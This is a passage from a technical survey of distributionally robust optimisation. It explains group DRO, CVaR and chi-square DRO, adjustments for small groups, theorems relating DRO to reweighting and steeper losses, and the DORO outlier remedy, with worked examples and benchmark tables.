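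In this example, a model estimates a single number θ with squared loss. Every example has the value 0 in group A and 2 in group B. If A makes up 95% of the data, ERM gives θ = 0.1, with a loss of 0.01 on A and 3.61 on B. The group DRO solution is θ = 1, where both losses are 1. The table starts from the ERM solution and uses step sizes $\eta_q = 0.5$ and $\eta_\theta = 0.2$, which are much larger than usual so that three rounds are enough to show the effect.

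| Round | Group drawn | Loss | Factor on its weight | New weights (A, B) | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | B | 3.61 | 6.08 | 0.14, 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 2 | A | 0.57 | 1.33 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 3 | B | 1.69 | 2.33 | 0.09, 0.91 | 1.17 |

In round 1 the high loss on B raises its weight to 0.86, and the gradient step moves θ most of the way to 1. In round 2 the example from A pulls θ back only slightly because A's weight is small. Round 3 overshoots to θ = 1.17, where the loss is 1.38 on A and 0.68 on B, so A's weight will tend to recover in later rounds. The theoretical guarantee requires a convex loss. Because of these swings, it applies to the average of the parameters over all rounds, not to their final value.

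After any number of rounds, a group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q S_g)$, where $S_g$ is the sum of all the losses drawn from it so far, so early losses count as much as recent ones. Suppose that one group's loss stays 0.5 above another's and $\eta_q$ is 0.01. The first group then has about 12 times the weight of the second after 500 draws from each, and about 22,000 times the weight after 2,000 draws from each.

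Giving more weight to the group with the highest loss serves the objective if extra training can lower that loss, but is harmful if the loss is high for some other reason. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained speech recognisers on sets of six languages, with each language as a group. Their training loss tends to be higher for longer recordings, so Spanish received a large weight in one set although the model transcribed it better than most of the others. In another set, a single language had nearly all the weight for long periods. Group DRO had a higher error rate on the worst language than their baseline in 7 of 14 comparisons.

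Their remedy includes dividing the loss ℓ in the exponent of step 2 by $q_g + s$, where s is a positive constant, so a group that already has a large weight gains less. The adversary's best choice is then to make $q_g + s$ proportional to the group's loss, provided that every weight stays positive, instead of putting all the weight on one group. Together with batches matched by length of audio, this change lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 comparisons.

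In practice, researchers process examples in small batches. Bartelds and colleagues average the loss for each group in the batch, use those averages to update the group weights, then update the model once on the weighted sum. The group weights add little computation, and Sagawa and colleagues measured a running time within 5% of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. Two other sampling methods have better convergence guarantees than drawing groups with equal probability. Soma and colleagues draw groups in proportion to their current weights, and *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) takes one example from every group in each round.

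### An adjustment for small groups

The objective uses training losses, but the aim is a low loss on new data. The gap between the two is usually larger for small groups, because a model can memorise a few dozen examples without learning what they have in common. In one group DRO model for Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group with a higher loss on new data.

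They add an estimate of this difference to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant tuned on held-out data. The square root comes from standard generalisation bounds, in which the possible error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

At C = 2 the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Their adjusted losses are equal only when the training loss on the smaller group is 0.23 lower, so training pushes that loss further down. The adjustments do not depend on θ, so they have no gradient and affect training by changing which group has the largest total. ERM averages the losses, so there the adjustments would add the same constant to every model's objective and would not change which model minimises it.

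On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%. The smaller effect on CelebA makes sense because even its smallest group has 1,387 images. For the same C, the gap between the adjustments for its smallest and largest groups is only a fifth of the gap in Waterbirds. The best value for Waterbirds was C = 2. At C = 4, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

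### Where the groups come from

People choose groups based on what they believe could go wrong. When the concern is a spurious correlation, the groups usually combine the label with the suspected attribute, and both are necessary. A classifier that looks only at the background of Waterbirds photographs correctly classifies 95% of the landbirds and 95% of the waterbirds in the training set, so an adversary limited to two groups defined by the label finds no problem. With groups defined by background alone, its accuracy is 98% on land and 85% on water. The classifier is wrong about every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, but this is visible only with the four groups that combine label and background.

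Defining groups by a named attribute requires someone to suspect the attribute in advance and to know its value for every training example. In MultiNLI a search for four words is enough, but people may have to look at each photograph in an image dataset. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) call such labelling costly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Adding attributes also multiplies the number of groups. Combining all eight identities in CivilComments with the label would give 512, many of them probably almost empty.

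Demographic groups can be defined without a theory of how the model will fail, but using them requires deciding whom to protect, as well as the group boundaries and personal data that CVaR DRO doesn't need.

Groups based on the source of the data, such as a hospital, a laboratory or a year, take less work to label because somebody has usually recorded the source. Using these groups assumes that future data will resemble a mixture of past sources.

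The model's own results can also define the groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* has a language model attempt each mathematics problem eight times per visit, and groups the problems by how often at least one attempt succeeded over recent visits. A problem changes group only when this rate crosses a boundary by some margin, because otherwise chance would move it back and forth. Compared with training on all problems equally, reweighting these groups raised the share of test problems solved within eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13% across three model sizes. The method needs no group labels, but it gives the adversary back some of the freedom that fixed groups remove, because problems the model repeatedly fails end up in the same group.

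*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that some groupings raise worst-group accuracy and others lower it, so the choice of groups can determine whether the method helps. Group labels on held-out data also matter, because they are needed to choose settings by worst-group accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings for group DRO by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 14.9 points across four benchmarks.

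### Fixed weights instead of an adversary

With group labels, one could also drop the adversary and give each example a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, so that every group counts equally. In the example with values of 0 and 2, this gives θ = 1, the same answer as group DRO.

They agree there only because the two losses have the same shape. Suppose instead that the same error produces four times as much loss on group B, so that B's loss is 4(θ − 2)². Equal weights now give θ = 1.6, with losses of 2.56 on A and 0.64 on B. Group DRO gives θ = 1.33 and a loss of 1.78 on both. Fixed weights would reach this solution only if A had two thirds of the weight and B one third, and these weights cannot be worked out from the group sizes.

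Idrissi and colleagues compared the approaches on the four benchmarks. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and data set, and ran each combination five times. Reweighting draws examples so that each group appears equally often. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | ERM | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
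|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Group DRO has the highest average across the four benchmarks, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, group DRO and reweighting both average 81.3%, and subsampling averages 82.2%. Subsampling was also about seven times as fast as group DRO per pass through the data. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found MultiNLI to be the exception, as fixed weights did slightly worse than ERM on it.

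Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the correlation in MultiNLI is too mild for balancing to help. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing discards useful data to remove a minor problem. Lost data cannot be the full explanation, because subsampling keeps a similar share of MultiNLI (4.4%) and Waterbirds (4.7%), where it did best. Another likely reason is that a group's size does not reliably indicate its difficulty in MultiNLI. Weighting groups by inverse size favours entailment with a negation, the smallest group, but the ERM model that Liu and colleagues trained did much worse on neutral pairs with a negation.

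### A robust solution as ordinary training on another mixture

If the right fixed weights were known, would the adversary still be necessary? Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove that the two approaches are closely related. They study a slightly more general problem, in which each group has a calibration constant $r_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \big\{ L_g(\theta) - r_g \big\}$$

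Setting every constant to zero gives plain group DRO, and setting $r_g = -C/\sqrt{n_g}$ gives the adjustment for small groups. Their theorem is that any local minimum θ* of this problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training on some fixed mixture of the groups, meaning that the gradient of the mixture's average loss is zero at θ*.

The proof is by contradiction. If no weighted average of the group losses' gradients at θ* were zero, some direction would lower every group's loss at once. A small step in that direction would also lower the maximum, so θ* would not be a local minimum. In the first example, the gradients at θ = 1 are 2 for group A and −2 for group B, and equal weights cancel them.

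When the losses are convex, a stationary point is a minimum, so training on the right mixture can produce the DRO solution. This can fail for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In Słowik and Bottou's counterexample, the two group losses are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny term that keeps the best w finite. Their maximum is lowest at w = 0, where both are 0.76. But w = 0 is also a local maximum of their average, so ordinary training on the equal mixture would move away from it. At w = 3, for example, the losses are about 1.00 and −0.96, which is much better on average but worse for one group. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example, in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

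Słowik and Bottou expect such cases to be rare in large networks, whose losses curve downwards in few directions during training, but they say this needs more evidence. If they are right, it is unsurprising that reweighting and group DRO score similarly on three of the four benchmarks. The adversary would then be useful in practice because it searches for the weights during training. Nobody can determine these weights in advance from the data alone, because they depend on the model, the loss, the groups and the calibration constants.

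The choice of constants matters a great deal. A converse theorem shows that any local minimum of ordinary training on any mixture is also a local minimum of some calibrated DRO problem, namely the one that sets each $r_g$ to the group's loss at that point. Even the ERM solution θ = 0.1 is such a minimum, with constants of 0.01 for A and 3.61 for B, since any move from there raises one group's loss above its constant. Calling a model robust therefore requires deciding which differences between groups are acceptable, and using plain group DRO means deciding that equal losses are equally good.

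*On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation* (Słowik, Bottou and colleagues, 2022) recommends the less arbitrary choice of setting each constant to the lowest loss that the same type of model can achieve when trained for that group alone. DRO then looks for one model that does almost as well on each group as a specialised model would. That model cannot do better than the specialised models, so if their results are already unacceptable for some group, that group needs better data or a better model.

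## Why guarding against every sub-population is too cautious

Critics often call CVaR DRO and chi-square DRO pessimistic, for two different reasons. Sagawa and colleagues and Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, object that the methods train for distributions that would never occur and lose accuracy on the ones that do. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, argue that in classification the robust model predicts the same labels as an ordinary one, so the extra caution achieves nothing. Both complaints can be true of the same model, because DRO can greatly change the label probabilities while hardly changing which label is most probable.

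### Worst cases that could not occur

Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad uncertainty sets can produce "overly pessimistic models which optimize for implausible worst-case distributions". The CVaR adversary picks the examples with the highest losses, which depend on the labels as well as the inputs. This is harmful only if those examples don't resemble any population the model will be used on and lowering the loss on them makes the model worse elsewhere. Neither condition always holds.

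A model may have high losses on waterbirds on land because it never learned to recognise them. These photographs are a real population, and DRO is meant to give them more weight. But losses can also be high by chance. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 similar patients a 5% risk of a complication. About 50 of them will have one, with a loss of 3.0 each, while the other 950 have a loss of 0.05. At α = 0.05 the adversary picks those 50. No hospital will treat a population made up only of such cases, because nobody can select them until the outcomes are known.

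Distributionally robust optimisation over arbitrary sub-populations protects those with a high observed loss, which may be due to random noise, but the reason to worry about a sub-population is a high expected loss. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) relate this problem to gerrymandering in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*.

Implausible worst cases can also arise without labels. Oren and colleagues consider a language model, which assigns probabilities to sentences and has a high loss on those to which it assigns low probability. In their example, the training text contains six possible sentences, four from news stories and two from reviews. One of the six is ungrammatical and extremely rare. If α is low enough, CVaR DRO gives all six the same probability, so the model produces the ungrammatical sentence a sixth of the time. They therefore let the adversary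 reweight only whole topics.

### A model that is worse for both groups

An invented data set shows how much harm guarding against an implausible worst case can do. It has two labels and 1,000 examples, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 90 examples are mislabelled, and they can't be identified from their inputs. A confident model gives the correct label in group A a probability of about 0.90, and a hedging model gives it about 0.70. The table shows their losses.

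| Examples | Number | Confident model | Hedging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, correctly labelled | 810 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Group A, mislabelled | 90 | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Group B, easier | 80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Group B, harder | 20 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average on group A | 900 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Average on group B | 100 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Average on all examples | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | worst 100 | 2.27 | 1.19 |

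For both models, the 100 examples with the highest loss are the 90 mislabelled ones and ten from group B. The CVaR is therefore (90 × 2.35 + 10 × 1.50)/100 = 2.27 for the confident model and (90 × 1.22 + 10 × 0.90)/100 = 1.19 for the hedging model. CVaR DRO selects the hedging model, although it is worse on group A, on group B and on average. ERM and group DRO would both select the confident model. The group DRO objective is 0.62 for the confident model and 0.90 for the hedging model.

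Group B makes up a tenth of the data, so the CVaR guarantee covers it. Replacing the confident model with the hedging one lowers the guaranteed ceiling on B's loss from 2.27 to 1.19, but raises B's actual loss from 0.62 to 0.90. It also raises the number of misclassified examples in B from 20 to all 100, because with two labels, a loss above 0.69 means the correct label received a probability below one half.

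Much less noise would have the same effect. If the losses stay as in the table, 18 mislabelled examples in group A are enough for CVaR DRO to select the hedging model. The example assumes that the learner must choose between these two models, but a more flexible model might hedge on group A without doing worse on group B.

### An adversary that cannot see the labels

Duchi and colleagues remove the adversary's access to chance outcomes. Their adversary may reweight inputs but not labels, so an input's weight depends on its expected loss over all the labels it might have. In the threshold form of CVaR, this expected loss takes the place of the loss on each example:

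$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

Hiding the labels never raises the objective, because averaging the loss over the labels before taking the positive part lets low losses offset high ones. The ordinary CVaR objective counts only the high losses. The two objectives are equal if the input determines the label.

In the invented data set, nothing distinguishes the mislabelled inputs in group A from the others, so the confident model's expected loss is 0.33 on every input in that group. The worst tenth is now exactly group B. The objective is 0.62 for the confident model and 0.90 for the hedging model, so minimising it selects the confident model, whereas CVaR DRO selected the hedging model. Duchi and colleagues show a similar effect by fitting a line through the origin to data that follow different patterns on either side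 of the origin. Only minimising the objective with hidden labels produces a line that fits both sides. ERM greatly underestimates the worst-case loss, and ordinary CVaR DRO overestimates it.

This approach requires an estimate of the expected loss at each input, but most data sets contain only one label per input. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss changes smoothly from one input to the next. The convergence rate they can guarantee is then slow when inputs have many dimensions. With nine dimensions and the second-power version of their bound, halving the estimation error could take about 1,000 times as much data. They report that the method does better in practice than this rate implies.

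Hiding the labels can also make the adversary too weak. A model might predict reoffending from the type of crime alone, when income and location also matter but go unrecorded. The same crime can then carry a different risk in different groups. A group's high losses would reflect this real difference, which an adversary restricted to inputs could miss. Duchi and colleagues extend their method to allow for limited differences of this kind. An adversary that sees the labels is therefore too pessimistic when high losses come from noise, but not necessarily when they come from unmeasured factors.

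### Why the worst-case error rate adds nothing

Hu and colleagues begin with the error rate, by which people usually judge a classifier. For CVaR DRO, the argument takes only a few lines. Let a model make errors on a share e of N examples, so that eN examples have a 0-1 loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The adversary can put a probability of at most 1/(αN) on each error. If e is at most α, the errors together receive eN/(αN) = e/α. If e is larger, there are enough errors to absorb all the probability. The CVaR of the error rate is therefore

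$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big\{1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

This number depends on the model only through its error rate, e. When e is below α, the number ranks models exactly as the error rate does, and when e is α or higher, all models tie. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a classifier with the lowest error rate always has the lowest CVaR. If its error rate is below α, every classifier with a higher error rate has a higher CVaR.

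In the earlier example, the first model gets 2% of a large majority and 40% of a 5% minority wrong, while the second gets 5% of each group wrong. Their overall error rates are 3.9% and 5%. When α equals the minority's share, the CVaR of the error rate is 78% for the first model and 100% for the second. Minimising CVaR therefore selects the first model, despite its 40% error rate on the minority, because the adversary can pick errors from anywhere in the data and the second model makes more errors overall.

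Hu and colleagues' first theorem extends this result to every uncertainty set that limits an f-divergence. The f-divergences include the chi-square divergence and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of w ln w over the weights w. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 1, ranking models by it gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate. Once a model's worst-case error rate reaches 1, so does that of every model with a higher ordinary error rate.

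The proof shows that the adversary gains nothing by weighting some errors more than others, so it can give all errors one weight and all correct predictions another. The worst-case error rate then depends only on how many errors there are. If a second model makes more errors, the adversary can put the same total probability on them with less extreme weights. This uses less of the permitted divergence, so the adversary can use the rest to put more probability on errors.

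The theorem holds for the training sample as well as the true distribution. Choosing the setting with the lowest worst-case error rate therefore means choosing the one with the lowest ordinary error rate, unless the worst-case rates are all 1.

### The same labels with different probabilities

Training uses a surrogate loss, so the result for the 0-1 loss does not show what DRO learns. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers surrogate losses, but only under strong assumptions. The learner must know the true data distribution and be free to choose any function as its model. The loss must be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising its average over all functions gives the classifier with the lowest possible error rate. It must also treat the classes symmetrically. Cross-entropy and the usual losses for two classes meet both conditions. The function that defines the divergence must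 be differentiable, which is true for chi-square and KL divergence but not for CVaR, because its penalty on a weight jumps from zero to infinity at the cap.

Under these assumptions, the DRO model predicts the most probable label under the training distribution for every input to which the adversary gives any weight. DRO leaves the predictions on other inputs undetermined, but at least one solution predicts the most probable label there too. DRO can therefore give the same classifier as ordinary training with unlimited data.

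Suppose the DRO model predicted the rarer of two labels at some input. The adversary must then have given the rarer label so much extra weight that it outweighed the more common one. But a model that predicts the rarer label has a higher loss on the more common one, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by moving some weight back. This would also make the weights more equal, which does not increase the divergence. The adversary's original weights were therefore not its best choice, so the DRO model cannot predict the rarer label.

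The theorem covers only the predicted label, and the predicted probabilities can still change a great deal. CVaR gives a simple example, although the theorem does not cover it. Suppose every patient has the same 5% risk of a complication. The adversary multiplies the weight of patients with complications by up to 1/α, and a model trained with cross-entropy matches their reweighted share. It predicts a risk of 10% at α = 0.5 and 20% at α = 0.25. At α = 0.1 or below, it predicts 50%, because any higher prediction would give patients without complications the larger loss, and the adversary would upweight them instead. The predicted label remains "no complication" until the predicted risk reaches 50%, but that risk can be several times too high.

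### A steeper loss

Hu and colleagues' third theorem drops the assumptions of unlimited data and unlimited models. It covers any differentiable loss and any model with a single numerical output ŷ that gradient methods can train, including a neural network for two classes. Take a stationary point of DRO on the training data, meaning parameters at which the gradient of the objective is zero. The theorem shows that ERM with a different, "steeper" loss has a stationary point at the same parameters. One loss is steeper than another if

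$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}$$

where h is never negative, is not constant and never falls as the loss rises. A steeper loss therefore makes the gradient relatively larger on examples that the model gets badly wrong.

The proof uses two properties of the adversary's weights: they depend only on the losses, and they never fall as the losses rise. At the stationary point, the DRO gradient is a sum of ordinary gradients, each multiplied by the adversary's weight. Setting h equal to that weight gives a steeper loss whose ordinary gradient at that point is the same weighted sum. For chi-square DRO, the weight is proportional to $(\ell - \eta)_+$, the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold η, so the steeper loss is proportional to $(\ell - \eta)_+^2$. If the loss is convex and the model is linear, the DRO solution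 is also the global minimum of ERM with the steeper loss.

In classification with two labels, a common alternative to the logistic loss is the exponential loss, which is steeper, with $h(\ell) = e^\ell$. When a model gives the correct label a probability of 2%, the logistic loss is 3.9, and the gradient of the exponential loss is 50 times that of the logistic loss. A single mislabelled example can therefore affect the model much more.

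Hu and colleagues also prove that the steeper version of a convex, calibrated loss for two classes is itself convex and calibrated, as long as the adversary gives some weight to an example exactly on the boundary between the classes. This condition always holds for KL divergence. For CVaR with the logistic loss, it fails when the training error rate exceeds α, because the threshold η is then above 0.69, the loss at the boundary.

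From this they conclude that DRO, like ERM, is a way of finding the best classifier on the training distribution, and that in classification the harm the steeper loss does through outliers outweighs its gain in robustness. The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion, because calibration guarantees the best classifier only when the learner can choose any function. A learner restricted to linear classifiers has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, and two calibrated losses can lead to different trade-offs. The third theorem therefore shows that DRO is equivalent to a form of ERM, but not that it gives the same model as ERM with the original loss.

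### Making examples share a weight

All three proofs rely on the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. Hu and colleagues propose removing this freedom. The user sorts the training examples into categories, and all examples in a category share one weight. The categories can be the class labels, finer sub-categories, or the times and places of data collection. The result resembles group DRO, except that a divergence limits how far the categories' shares can move.

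For a small radius δ, with the chi-square divergence defined without the factor of one half, the worst-case error rate becomes

$$\text{ordinary error rate} + \sqrt{\delta} \times \text{standard deviation of the error rate across categories}$$

The score now depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are. With δ = 0.5 and the majority and minority as the two categories, the model with error rates of 2% on the majority and 40% on the minority scores 3.9% + 0.71 × 8.3% = 9.8%. The model with 5% on both scores 5%. CVaR ranked the two models in the opposite order.

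Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear classifiers on eight data sets. They used KL divergence with a radius of 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits of each data set. They used the class labels as the categories in eight comparisons. In four more, they merged the original classes into fewer, broader ones and used the originals as sub-categories. The table gives some of the results. "Unstructured" DRO weights each example separately, while "structured" DRO weights whole categories. The worst-case error is the highest error rate that reweighting the categories within the radius can produce.

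| Data set and categories | Ordinary error: ERM | Unstructured | Structured | Worst-case error: ERM | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, classes | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| blood, classes | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| phishing, classes | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| satimage, classes | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
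| letter, classes | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| letter, sub-categories | 17.5% | 28.0% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |

On "adult", where the task is to predict from census data whether somebody has a high income, unstructured DRO made almost no difference to either error rate. Structured DRO cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Across all 12 comparisons, structured DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 and a higher ordinary error in 11. With sub-categories on "letter", it reduced the worst-case error by nine points but nearly doubled the ordinary error. Hu and colleagues measured the worst case with the same categories, divergence and radius that structured DRO trained on, so these results show that it achieves its own objective but don't show whether it would protect against other shifts.

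Unstructured DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all 12 comparisons, and a higher worst-case error in nine. It therefore did not simply reproduce the ERM classifier. Hu and colleagues suggest that the steeper loss made unstructured DRO too sensitive to outliers. This fits the third theorem, although the experiments did not isolate the effect of outliers.

The probabilities changed much more than the labels. On "adult", the average log loss on ordinary test data was 0.33 for ERM and 0.65 for unstructured DRO. A model that always gives each of the two labels a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69. Unstructured DRO also scored 0.69 on "blood" and another two-class data set, "fourclass", so its probabilities there carried almost no information.

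The radius explains this result. A sub-population with a share α has a KL divergence of ln(1/α) from the whole, so a radius of 0.5 covers only sub-populations that make up at least 61% of the data. But the same radius lets the adversary raise an error rate of 15.3% to about 59%, by giving more weight to every error and less to every correct prediction. Giving both labels about the same probability is a sensible defence against an adversary that can make the model wrong more often than right. Unstructured DRO achieved its objective on "adult", where its worst-case log loss over all reweightings of the examples was 0.69, compared with 1.28 for ERM. However, that objective was of little use to anybody who wanted informative predictions.

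### What the theorems leave open

In regression, people usually train and test with the same loss, so the equivalence for the 0-1 loss does not apply. Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss may give real robustness there, but warn that outliers can dominate the training. However, Duchi and Namkoong prove that if a linear model is correct and its errors have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the true parameters minimise the DRO objective for every f-divergence. Any other parameters make large errors more likely, so the same parameters are best for both the average and the worst case. DRO leads to a different model when none of the available models can fit everybody at once.

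The theorems also don't cover uses of a classifier that depend on its predicted probabilities. A doctor who orders a test whenever the risk exceeds 10% would treat a prediction of 5% differently from one of 20%, although both give the label "no complication". DRO does change such decisions, but the examples above suggest that it often makes them worse if the test population resembles the training population.

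Zhai and colleagues avoid the equivalence by using randomised classifiers, which pick one of several models at random for each prediction. The expected loss on an example can then lie between 0 and 1. In their example, five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of the five classify any given example correctly. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the error rate is 100% for each model alone but only 20% for a random choice among them, while the average accuracy stays at 90%. They prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error rate. They train these classifiers by boosting, which adds models one at a time to correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

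Randomising helps groups, because no group with at least a tenth of the data can now have an expected error rate above 20%. But it spreads the same number of errors over more people. Here, a majority vote of the five models would classify every example correctly. Randomising is more useful when a majority vote would not correct the models' errors.

Restricted classifiers can also gain from DRO without randomness, as Duchi and Namkoong found with a linear classifier and typed digits. This is consistent with the first theorem, which compares the worst error rates over all permitted reweightings. Typed digits are one sub-population, and a model can do better on them without lowering its worst-case error rate over all reweightings. Duchi and Namkoong say that their procedure "can be conservative", and they suspect that the gains on typed digits were not always large because typed digits differ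 from the worst case that DRO trained the model for.

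## Mislabelled, unusual and inherently hard examples

A training example can have a high loss because the model fits a learnable kind of example poorly, because the label is wrong, or because the outcome is unpredictable from the input. Extra weight helps only in the first case. It trains the model to reproduce wrong labels, and it distorts the predicted risk when the outcome depends on chance, as with the patients' complications. CVaR DRO and chi-square DRO add weight in all three cases, because their adversaries set the weights using only the size of the loss.

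### Why the loss cannot reveal its cause

Zhai and colleagues prove that no learner can always tell genuine hard cases from outliers, which are examples from outside the population of interest. Their proof uses a choice between two models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one model has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training examples and 0 on the rest, while the other has a loss of 0.5 on every example.

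If the 1% are genuine, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1 for the bold model and 0.5 for the cautious one, so the cautious model is better by 0.5. If they are outliers, the bold model's CVaR on the genuine data is 0, so it is better by 0.5. The training set is the same in both cases, so any rule for choosing between the models will pick the worse one in one of the cases, however much data the learner collects.

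### Removing and adding outliers

Zhai and colleagues tested how much outliers matter in practice using COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 people and measured its accuracy on four overlapping groups: white people, people of other races, men and women. CVaR DRO and chi-square DRO both had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy was unstable during training. But the DRO objective fell steadily on both training and test data, so the optimiser was working.

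The researchers then trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated the process on the remaining data. After five rounds, they had deleted 1,000 examples. Both forms of DRO trained stably and performed well on the remaining 4,049. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM performed slightly worse, while DRO again became inaccurate and unstable.

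The label flips are better evidence than the deletions, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. The deletions are harder to interpret because ERM is only about 69% accurate on this task, so many of the 1,000 deleted people probably had correct records but behaved in ways that could not be predicted from the data. *Contextures* (2025), which retells the experiment, acknowledges the objection that high-loss examples are not necessarily outliers.

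### Discarding the highest losses first

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose is DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It discards the share ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. Formally, it minimises the DRO objective on the most favourable distribution P′ that makes up a share 1 − ε of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{P'} \Big\{ \text{DRO}(\theta; P') \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P \Big\}$$

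where $\tilde P$ can be any distribution. In each batch, the algorithm sorts the losses, sets aside the highest ones, finds the best threshold η for the others and takes a gradient step. It deletes nothing permanently, so an example that it discards now can count later, once the model has changed.

The ten examples with losses of 0.1 (five times), 0.2, 0.3, 1, 2 and 6 have a CVaR of 3 at α = 0.3. With ε = 0.1, DORO discards the example with a loss of 6, and the worst 30% of the other nine have an average loss of 1.19. In the invented data set with 90 mislabelled examples, setting ε to 9% removes exactly those examples, and DORO selects the confident model that CVaR DRO rejected.

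Zhai and colleagues bound the gap in performance between the model that minimises the DORO objective on contaminated data and the best model for the clean data. If the loss has a finite fourth moment and a share $\varepsilon$ of the data are outliers, the gap in CVaR is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, and the gap in the chi-square objective to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Reducing outliers from 1% to 0.1% therefore divides the first bound by 5.6 but the second by only 1.8. Matching lower bounds show that no method can improve on these rates in general.

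They also bound the loss on the worst group in the clean data. It is at most the larger of two numbers: three times the CVaR-DORO objective, and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss of every permitted model. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 this is 3σ. A model that always gives two labels equal probability has a cross-entropy of 0.69 on every example, so if the learner may choose that model, 3σ is at least 2.1. A ceiling three times as high as the loss of a coin toss guarantees very little.

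DORO can also discard the group it should protect. Blond men are 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so ε = 0.01 allows DORO to discard all of them. A batch of 400 photographs contains 3.4 blond men on average, and even at ε = 0.005 DORO discards two photographs from each batch. If the model does worst on blond men, both discarded photographs may well show blond men.

### What DORO gained

The table shows the test accuracies that Zhai and colleagues measured. For CelebA they defined 16 overlapping groups by combining hair colour with eight attributes, such as gender, age and hairstyle, so the worst-group figures are not directly comparable with those for the usual four groups.

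| Method | COMPAS: average | COMPAS: worst | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst | CivilComments: average | CivilComments: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3% | 68.8% | 95.0% | 53.9% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| CVaR DRO | 68.5% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4% | 69.1% | 92.9% | 72.2% | 90.5% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9% | 67.3% | 83.9% | 67.8% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
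| Chi-square DORO | 69.6% | 69.2% | 82.2% | 68.3% | 90.1% | 67.2% |

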